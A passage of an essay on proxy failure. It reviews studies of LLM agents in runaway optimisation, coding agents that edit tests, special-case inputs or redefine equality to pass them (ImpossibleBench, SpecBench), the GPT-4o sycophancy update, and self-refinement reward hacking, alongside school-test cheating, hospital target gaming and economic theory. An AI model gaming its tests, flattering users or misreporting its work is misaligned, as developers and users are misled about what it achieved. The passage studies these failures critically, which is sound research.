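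Following the scores correctly would have produced the right behaviour in these runs, so they are not cases of a faulty proxy. Near the end of the second run, the model was failing badly by the score as well as by the goal, since it earned 325 points for consuming 325 units and lost about 110,000 for being so far above the target.

In another task, the model could add at most ten units per step to two totals, with diminishing returns from each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put nearly everything into the first total and finished with 1,076 and 154. An even split would have earned about a third more, before counting the explicit penalty for imbalance.

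Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may have learned in training to treat more as better, or they may have been copying their own recent actions. Copying could produce runaway behaviour without any tendency to maximise, so the results don't establish that the models were pursuing a goal of their own.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that the models usually didn't recover once their behaviour had changed. An explicit reminder to balance the two totals helped considerably but did not prevent every failure. They describe individual runs rather than failure rates, and both models are well out of date. The evidence is most useful as a warning about short tests, since an agent that behaves well for 40 steps may not do so for 100.

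### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents are a more realistic case. They can write more code than developers have time to read, so developers rely on automated tests. The share of tests that a program passes is a proxy for the goal, which is a program that does what its users need.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents exploit tests that they cannot pass honestly. The researchers altered tests to contradict the written specification and told the agents to prioritise the specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. Any agent that passes must have broken the specification. Some agents edited the tests, some wrote special code for the tested inputs, and some redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

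When the researchers changed a single expected answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 exploited the tests in 76 per cent of tasks from large software projects but only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles. In another version, where they added tests that contradicted existing ones, how often GPT-5 exploited the tests depended heavily on its instructions and the options available to it.

| Change | Tasks | Rate before | Rate after |
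|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | software projects | 66% | 54% |
| The agent can stop and ask for human help | software projects | 54% | 9% |

The loosest instructions required the agent both to follow the specification and to pass every test, which was impossible. The rate on the puzzles stayed above 85 per cent even when the researchers dropped the requirement to pass every test. The strict instructions required the agent to stop and report any faulty test.

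Agents also exploited tests more when they had more attempts. On the software projects, letting them try again after a failure raised their average success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and their exploitation of the contradictory tests from 33 to 38 per cent.

The effect of capability was mixed. On the software projects, models that did better on the original tasks generally exploited the altered tests more often, but within Anthropic's family, the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that the rate fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, though it could not rule out that exploitation had moved to harder tasks. In its main comparison, three commercial coding agents each wrote the expected answers directly into their programs in at most 2.1 per cent of clearly worded problems, but in 22 to 44 per cent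 of ambiguous ones, which is two to four of only nine problems.

Results on larger programs make that possibility more plausible. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as real users would. A database might pass separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows but fail when a query did both.

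Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. The gap was also larger on larger tasks. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

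Honest mistakes can also cause a gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating all of it as reward hacking. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tried to build a database and made mistakes in combining its features would also have a gap. In both cases, a developer who relied on the visible tests would think the program was better than it is. A more capable agent should make fewer honest mistakes but may be better at exploiting tests, so the two problems need different remedies.

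This difference may also explain why the two benchmarks give conflicting results about capability. The only way to pass *ImpossibleBench* is to exploit the tests, but an agent can pass *SpecBench* by building the program properly, and more capable agents are better at that.

The gap between visible and hidden scores persisted as agents spent more steps revising their programs, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. This doesn't show that the programs got worse, because the gap also widens when visible scores improve faster than hidden ones. The evidence that continued optimisation lowers true value is therefore weaker for coding agents than for the simulated tasks.

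### Gradual or sudden decline, and what toy worlds can establish

True reward declined gradually in some experiments, suddenly in others, and not at all in the rest. It did not decline as the networks grew for four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies, and it never fell from a peak in about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments.

Whether a decline looks sudden depends partly on what the researchers vary. In the geometric model, increasing the pressure on one agent can move it slowly along a face and gradually lower its true reward. An agent that has fully maximised its proxy is usually at a corner, and a slight change in the proxy can send it to a distant corner with a very different true reward. A sudden change can also happen when a more capable agent finds a strategy that a weaker one couldn't carry out, as with the car on the slip road. Developers could catch a gradual decline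 by checking true value regularly, but results from weaker agents may not help them predict a sudden one.

The simulated tasks are good evidence that these failures can happen and of how they happen, but not of how often capable systems will fail. In one respect, the simulations probably exaggerate the danger, because their agents knew nothing about the goal except the proxy, whereas a coding agent can read the specification and ask for help when the tests contradict it. But they also confine the agent to a small world where the worst outcome is a low score. A capable agent with access to real software and records has many more ways to raise its score, including some that its developers haven't thought of, and it can do damage that a restart won't undo.

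## What deployed AI systems and human institutions show

Outside a simulator, nobody can measure true reward directly. The many examples of measures going wrong in practice can't test whether a little optimisation helps and a lot does harm. A useful case needs a known difference in how hard people or machines pursued a measure, and a separate measurement of the goal behind it. Two AI products and two public services come reasonably close to meeting both requirements.

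### A chatbot that became too agreeable

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own,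 together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a small change of weights could do this. Suppose the older signals give a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher combined score until the ratings carry more than a third of the weight, after which the flattering answer scores higher and training favours it.

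In OpenAI's tests before the release, the model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI chose to go with the users' reactions over the experts' unease and released the model. By Sunday, after two days of watching how people used it, the company could see that something was wrong.

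The trial with users was a weak check because it relied heavily on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, namely whether people liked an answer when they saw it. A larger trial would have measured this more precisely but would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

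This case counts against the idea that modest changes are safe. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle but afterwards concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" for a product that 500 million people used each week. Its accounts don't include measurements of flattery before and after the update, so they can't show whether a lower weight on users' ratings would have improved the model. They also omit how often expert testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a release even when the numbers look good, which will prevent some failures and probably delay some improvements.

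### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger on each one. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this proxy with what users said they wanted to see.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each. One contained the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, and the other contained the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users read all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar posts.

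Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than posts in the unranked feed, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the unranked feed's political posts. The algorithm's political posts also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and reading them left users angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking increased engagement, as people spent more time on the site.

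By the users' own ratings, optimising for engagement did a little good on average but some harm on political posts. An average over all posts would have hidden the harm. The comparison involves only one strength of ranking, so it can't show whether a gentler version would have avoided that harm. It also covers a single moment. Writers may learn to produce whatever the algorithm promotes, which would change the unranked feed too, and users choose whom to follow partly from what the algorithm has shown them.

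Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's twenty or so posts by the user's own ratings, which reduced anger and political hostility in the feed. Nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also had fewer posts from political opponents, so stated preferences, too, are an incomplete measure for anyone who thinks people should encounter opposing views. Breaking ties between equally rated posts in favour of less hostile ones reduced hostility without increasing users' exposure to their own side.

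*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of Twitter, now called X, compared the feed with users' stated values instead. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then correlated each user's ranking of the values with the values in posts from accounts they followed, posts they reacted to and posts the algorithm promoted to them. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

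| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they mark as favourites | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that didn't, especially for Democrats. A replication found the same for Democrats but a slightly positive correlation (0.04) for Republicans.

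The likely explanation is how the algorithm weights different reactions. People often reply to posts because they object to them, so replies reveal the least about what people value. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the reactions in the study, but X is known to give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. At that maximum, if every other reaction counted the same as a favourite, replies would contribute about two thirds of the total score, so they could influence what people see more than any other reaction.

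Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of them. They haven't tested this, and their data on users' own reactions came from only 149 people.

The study doesn't establish that X's users would be happier with an unranked feed. People can enjoy arguing, and they may want posts that express values they don't hold. In the earlier audit, users slightly preferred the ranked posts when asked about each one. Whether the algorithm seems to serve users well depends partly on whether researchers ask them about particular posts or about their values.

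### High-stakes tests in Chicago

In 1996–97 Chicago's public schools introduced penalties for low scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam that the city had given for many years. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score to move up a year. Schools where fewer than 15 per cent of pupils met national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Pupils also took a state exam that carried no such penalties, so researchers can use it to check whether pupils had learned more in general.

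Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago's results with the city's earlier trend and with results in other cities without a similar policy. He estimated that the policy raised Iowa test scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading. Scores on the state exam kept rising but showed no similar jump. After Jacob adjusted for earlier trends and changes in the school population, the policy's estimated effect on state scores was slightly negative.

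Jacob then looked at individual questions on the Iowa test. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as arithmetic, but only 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation and word problems. Teachers had apparently concentrated on what the test emphasised. In reading, pupils gained 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 on the last fifth, probably because they kept trying for longer. Scores also improved in science and social studies, which didn't count towards the penalties, but the gains in maths and reading were two to four times as large.

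Schools also had a reason to keep weak pupils out of the official results. The proportion of pupils in special education, where many scores didn't count, rose from 11.6 to 13.9 per cent.

In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob warned against concluding that the gains were fake. The two exams covered different skills, and pupils may have stopped trying on the state exam once the Iowa test decided their future. Before 1996 the state exam had arguably mattered more, because newspapers published its results every year. Pressure may therefore have caused part of the earlier rise in state exam scores, which would make that rise a poor guide to what would have happened without the new policy. Jacob also argued that a narrow gain can still be worth having, since a child who learns to add fractions has learned something useful even if their score on another exam stays the same.

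Jacob found that the weakest schools, which were in danger of probation, made the largest gains on the Iowa test and that their state scores didn't change significantly. State scores fell in the strongest schools, by 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in maths, although those schools had little risk of probation. If stronger pressure on a proxy reduces true value, state scores should have fallen most in the weakest schools. Those schools may have had more room to improve by honest means, like the optimiser with unspent budget in the resource model.

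### Cheating and controlled retests

Some of the improvement in test scores was fraudulent. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, for example by altering answer sheets. To detect cheating, they looked for classes where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely series of answers.

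They checked this method in 2002, when the city let them retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table gives average gains since the previous year, in points on the test's scale.

| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the city | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |
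| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The classes with large gains and ordinary-looking answers kept nearly all of their progress, so some teachers had achieved a great deal. But a city that rewarded the largest reported gains would have ranked the suspected cheats above these teachers, even though the suspects' pupils had learned less. This fits the earlier models in which worse options have larger errors. In other classes, cheating made poor teaching look average.

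Cheating became much more common in low-achieving classrooms after the policy began, but not in average or high-achieving ones. Jacob and Levitt describe the change in incentives as relatively minor, since the city didn't replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years. A proxy can therefore start to fail under light pressure if the people it measures can alter the result. Teachers cheated less where it was harder, such as in mixed-grade classes where students took two different tests. Yet Jacob calculated that cheating accounted for only a tiny part of the city's gains. Most came from effort and from teaching the skills on the test.

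Evidence from elsewhere suggests that such policies produce some general learning. Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* describes a review of 14 studies of American states that rewarded or penalised schools, and two studies of a later national law. On a separate national test with no penalties attached, the policies raised achievement by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. That is much less than the gains on Chicago's Iowa test, though the programmes differed.

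### Waiting-time targets in England

From 2001 the British government published star ratings for hospitals, ambulance services and other public health organisations in England. The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of targets, but a few key ones, many of them about waiting times, counted most. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without this system, so Bevan and Hood (2006) treated them as a natural comparison in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

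England's official waiting-time figures improved. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By spring 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using the departments. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had officially waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

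Ambulance services are an especially clear case of pressure increasing while the measure stayed the same. Their target since 1996 had been to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

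Some of this was manipulation. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and recorded times clustered suspiciously at eight minutes. Some services classed under 10 per cent of calls as life-threatening, while others classed over 50 per cent that way. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival, which tied up vehicles that other people might have needed.

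Patients' own reports provide a partial check on the official figures. In a survey for 2002–03, 69 per cent said they had spent less than four hours in accident and emergency. By 2004–05 this had risen to 77 per cent, still well below the official figure of 96 per cent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they did notice an improvement. The National Audit Office also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

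The targets did the most damage where they left something out. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. New and returning patients competed for the same clinic time, just as the features in the resource model compete for the same budget. The hospital's improved waiting figures didn't reflect the harm. The star ratings also revealed little about the quality of treatment. Another study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and how well it cared for critically ill adults.

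Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because the government had never systematically audited the figures. Nicholas Timmins, later quoted by LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, had "no doubt" that the system worked and said that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". These judgements are compatible, since waiting times can fall a great deal while other kinds of care get worse. Judging whether patients were better off overall requires weighing a shorter wait for thousands of people against blindness for a few.

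Gaming may also grow while the pressure to meet targets stays the same. Bevan and Hood distinguish staff who report their own failures, staff who try honestly to meet the targets, and staff who share the government's aims but manipulate the figures when they have a reason and an opportunity. Some honest managers may start to manipulate figures too when they see others rewarded for it. A measure that worked in its first year could therefore be much less reliable by its fifth.

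### Gaming, breakdown and changed values

These cases can't show how often proxies fail. OpenAI published a detailed account of one update because it went badly, and researchers have more reason to investigate a school system where they suspect cheating. The review of American school policies is less exposed to this selection bias because it covers many programmes, and it found a small benefit on average.

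These examples also have different causes. Neth uses the term "proxy failure" for cases in which maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, a term taken from a multidisciplinary review by John and colleagues in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (2024). A common term is useful for comparing a school with a reward model, but it can hide how much the remedies differ. If a teacher changes an answer sheet, better security would solve the problem, because the exam is still a good measure of what honest pupils know. Security wouldn't help with a welfare index that is wrong about an unfamiliar society, because nobody has cheated.

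Schools and hospitals provide little evidence about extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship breaks down far from where people observed it, because Chicago's pupils didn't reach scores that no child had ever reached and English hospitals didn't start practising a new kind of medicine. These institutions show how people behave when they understand a measure and have something to gain from it, so they are more relevant to coding agents that edit their own tests than to a planner who relies on an index too far outside the range of past observations.

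Measures can also change what people want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where people adopt a simplified metric as their own goal. For example, someone might start counting steps to become healthier and end up caring about the count. Nguyen argues that this distorts their values. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it unclear what, since simple measures are also useful.

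Value capture makes surveys less reliable as a check on a proxy. If teachers come to believe that good teaching means high scores, they will report that a testing policy has improved their teaching. Users who have learned to enjoy flattery may rate a flattering chatbot highly even after months of reflection. But people also change their values for good reasons, and someone who started running to meet a step count may have come to love running. Deciding whether the measure has served such people well requires choosing between their earlier values and their current ones, and more data on their satisfaction can't determine which to use.

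## Whether small decisions stay safe when there are many of them

The English eye hospital harmed its patients by postponing many appointments, though hardly any single postponement would have looked drastic. An imperfect model may be safe for each small choice and still lead, over many choices, to an outcome as extreme as a single large change would produce.

### A hundred small steps under one score

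The theorem about omitted values applies to steps of any size. In the example with happiness and beauty, an optimiser that raised happiness by a hundredth of a unit at a time would still end with no beauty after about 125 steps. If the proxy had several peaks, the optimiser might get stuck on a lower one first, but nobody can rely on that.

Selection adds up in the same way. A hundred small steps of exponential reweighting, each with β = 2, have the same effect as a single step with β = 200, because the exponents add. In Gans's example, where the worst of three outputs has the highest score, the expected true score rises for about the first 15 of these steps, then falls, and is below its starting level from about the 61st.

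None of the steps would alarm a developer who compared each version with the one before. The largest of the hundred steps has a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats, and together they add up to only 0.08, yet the final version is 2.30 nats from the original. The divergence of a small step grows with the square of its size, so splitting the same change into more steps makes the sum smaller.

Small steps therefore protect people only by giving them time to notice that the score has stopped tracking true value, and to correct it.

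### Noticing a slow decline

Neth thinks people can sometimes avoid harm by replacing one locally valid proxy with another as they go, or by stopping when true value starts to fall. Either way, they have to notice the fall. Neth warns that the effects of optimisation may be delayed, and that true value may fall for another reason, such as a natural disaster, while optimising the proxy is still helping.

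A decline can also be too gradual to detect. Suppose each of 100 updates to a chatbot lowers the quality of its answers by 0.01 standard deviations. If testers rate 1,000 answers from each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.045, so they have almost no chance of noticing the drop from any one update. They would need about 80,000 ratings per version for that drop to equal two standard errors. But the last version is one standard deviation worse than the first, which testers could detect with a few dozen ratings of each. A slow decline is therefore much easier to catch if testers compare new versions with an old one instead of with their immediate predecessors.

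The judge also has to remain reliable as the steps accumulate. Pan, He and colleagues tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) by having a language model revise 23 college application essays five times each. (This is a different Pan from the one behind the traffic simulations.) The same model was both author and judge. The judge wrote feedback and gave a score out of ten, and the author used these to rewrite the essay. Three human readers scored each version by the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

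With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' and stayed high, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. When a fresh copy of the same judge scored essays one at a time, its scores stayed close to the readers'. The gap apparently came from the revision history that the author and judge shared. When the two roles were given different amounts of that history, the gap between judge and readers was no longer statistically significant.

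The score itself drifted during the revisions, so the experiment involved more than many small steps under a fixed score. A judge that has followed every step may be a poor check on the result. With GPT-4, the judge was also too generous, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are old and five rounds is a short series, but *COBALT* (2026) found that recent models still exploit incorrect test results when they repeatedly revise a program.

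### When a model's advice changes its own evidence

A model that advises many people can also change the opinions its developers later use to correct it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI adviser and a group of people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements and reports their belief to the AI, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as new evidence, although part of it only repeats what they told the AI.

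Suppose there are N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's broadcast a weight of λ₂. Evidence that travels from the AI to the people and back again returns multiplied by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows each round until it outweighs new measurements, and the group settles on a value that isn't exactly right. With 100 people and equal weights, the product reaches 1 when each weight is 0.1. Raising both weights from 0.095 to 0.105 increases the product from 0.90 to 1.10, so a slight increase in trust can stop the group from learning the true value.

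The final value may still be close to the truth, because it is roughly a weighted average of the group's earlier measurements, and 100 people with independent errors may together get a good answer. The larger danger is that the early measurements all erred in the same direction, since later evidence can't then correct the group. The model also leaves out people who check facts elsewhere, and Qiu and colleagues regard the effect of such checks as an open question.

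They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each of which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two clusters and were nearly identical after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in other cases it increased. The falls are consistent with a feedback loop, but they might also have happened because the new versions attracted different users or tasks.

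### Shared errors and independent errors

When many decisions rely on the same model, its errors can add up even if no decision affects the next. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions, and a flaw in its model reduces value by 0.01 units each time. The total loss is 100 units. If the errors are instead independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 units, gains and losses partly cancel. The net gain or loss is then typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 unit.

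Independence helps only because these errors average zero. If 10,000 different models each lose 0.01 on average, the total loss is still about 100. But for errors that do average zero, even a weak correlation matters when there are many decisions. With N decisions, a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r between any two errors, the typical size of the total is

s · √( N · (1 + (N − 1) · r) ).

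| Correlation between errors | Typical size of the total over 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 100 |

A natural remedy is to have different people or models make the decisions, but each decision-maker may have a reason to use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten, but if they share one rule, they all reject the same 10 per cent. Using different models need not make each decision less accurate, since many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals.

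However, buying models from different companies may not provide much variety. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 42 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 8 per cent if the correlation is 0.77.

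The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models' mistakes have in common. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. If two forecasters rated every coin toss at 50 per cent plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, because both would be measured against the same unpredictable tosses. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly warns that two models may agree unusually often just because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Still, all three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", and averaging them would not remove that bias.

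Shared errors in advice also do harm only if people act on them. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no significant sign that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors. But the forecasters were unusually skilled, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

### A step towards the ideal can do harm

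Decisions can also interact, so a reform that would be right in an ideal world can do harm in this one. Economists call this the theory of the second best, after a theorem that Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Wiens (2019) explains in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that when the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, satisfying the others is in general no longer the best policy. The exceptions are problems whose parts are separable, which roughly means that the right choice in one part doesn't depend on the others.

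Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* gives an example with three goods that consumers value equally. Ideally the government would tax none of them. But if the first is untaxed and the government can't remove a 10 per cent tax on the second, the best tax on the third is 4.8 per cent. The tax on the second good makes people buy too little of it compared with the other two. Taxing the third as well corrects part of that imbalance but creates a new one between the first and the third.

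The rule that fewer taxes are better is a proxy that is locally valid at some tax rates but not at others. Cutting the third good's tax from 20 per cent helps until the rate reaches 4.8 per cent, but any cut from 4 per cent does harm. Abolishing the tax lowers welfare whenever the starting rate is below 9.8 per cent, so the reform is more likely to do harm when the economy is already close to the ideal. Abolishing a 4.8 per cent tax lowers welfare by only about 0.02 per cent, but a government that applied the same rule in hundreds of markets could not assume that such losses would cancel out.

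The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that reformers who can't tell which direction is better should follow the ideal rule anyway. Lipsey replies that Ng's assumptions favour making no change. Suppose welfare falls with the square of the distance from the best tax rate, and the current rate is three points away. A one-point change in the right direction reduces the squared distance from 9 to 4, a gain of 5. A one-point change in the wrong direction increases it to 16, a loss of 7. If the two directions are equally likely, the change loses 1 on average.

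This is only a weak case for the status quo. In the same example, a change is worthwhile once its chance of being in the right direction exceeds 58 per cent, so modest knowledge of the market is enough. Lipsey points out that welfare can't keep falling ever faster, since no tax on peanuts could destroy a country's welfare. Where the curve flattens, a random step can help on average. He concludes that no general rule can replace knowledge of the context, but that economists can still give good advice about narrower goals, such as where to build a bridge to reduce congestion.

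The theorem is less worrying when people judge outcomes by what they value for its own sake, rather than by means such as low taxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that if more of each such good is always better, the best achievable outcome may also be the one closest to the ideal. Wiens argues that the theorem also applies to values, so a society that can't achieve the ideal balance of freedom and security shouldn't necessarily seek the ideal balance of freedom and equality. His numerical example doesn't support this, because both balances reduce to the same equation, freedom = 2 × (equality × security)², so a society that can't achieve one can't achieve the other. The general theorem doesn't depend on this example.

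### Small projects that add up to a large one

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's gains and losses in money. The usual method is marginal, meaning it values each gain as if the project were too small to change how rich people are. Dietz and Hepburn (2010), in *On non-marginal cost-benefit analysis*, examine what happens when a project is large enough to change this.

Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics. A project that raises consumption by 10 per cent in one year then increases wellbeing by ln 1.1, or about 0.095. The marginal method gives 0.1, which is about 5 per cent too high, because it does not account for extra money mattering less as people get richer.

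The same error grows when an office approves many projects separately. If ten projects each add 10 per cent of the original consumption, consumption doubles and the true gain is ln 2, or 0.69. If the office assesses all ten against the original economy, it counts a gain of 1, which is 44 per cent too much. If it updates the value of extra money after each project, it counts 0.72, which is less than 4 per cent too much. Correcting the model between projects therefore removes most of the error, even though the projects are no smaller.

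In practice the error can go in either direction, and its size depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with η, which is 0 if extra money keeps its full value and 1 in the logarithmic case. Dietz and Hepburn used a climate model to value a global plan to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. With η at 0.5, the marginal method undervalued the plan by $25 trillion, about 30 per cent of its true value. With η at 1, two of three versions of the method rejected a slightly beneficial plan.

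They also studied a dam in Laos whose construction cost about 10 per cent of the country's annual consumption. The marginal method correctly showed that the dam was worth building when η was low, but could give the wrong answer when η was between 3 and 3.75. Many economists use values between 1 and 4, so the method's errors can change a decision within that range, though they often don't.

### Thresholds and permanent losses

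Correcting mistakes between steps works badly when harm appears all at once. Suppose the fish in a lake can survive up to 100 tonnes of waste, and a regulator receives 1,000 applications to discharge 0.2 tonnes each. If the regulator approves them one at a time and checks for damage after each discharge, it will find none until the 501st kills the fish.

Marginal reasoning can handle this if it includes risk. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 tonnes, each permit has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one that kills the fish. The regulator should then count a thousandth of the value of the fish against every application, including the first. A score based only on damage already visible leaves out this risk, and if the fish can't return, the regulator will discover the error too late to fix it.

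Permanent losses also change the case for having varied decision-makers. Suppose each of 10,000 decisions has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. If the risks all come from a single shared flaw, which has a one in 10,000 chance of existing, the chance of any disaster is only 0.01 per cent, but all 10,000 decisions fail if the flaw exists.

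The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so the better arrangement depends on what a single failure does. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, another can hire them, so variety helps. If 10,000 landowners can each decide whether to release rabbits in a country that has none, a single mistake is enough to introduce them, and variety makes at least one mistake more likely.

### Limiting the total change

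A limit on total change deals with the build-up of small changes more directly than a limit on each step. The regulator could cap the lake's waste at 50 tonnes, however many factories apply. Similarly, a developer can measure KL divergence from the original model instead of from the previous version. In Gans's example, a limit of 0.6 nats from the original would stop the optimisation near its best point, while a limit of 0.02 nats per step would never stop it.

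Such a limit fails if people keep resetting the baseline. A company that restarts its count after each release is again limiting only individual steps. Ten factories that each obey their own cap can together exceed what the lake can bear, so somebody has to track their combined total. The limit also covers only what people measure, so a limit on KL divergence could still allow rare, destructive actions.

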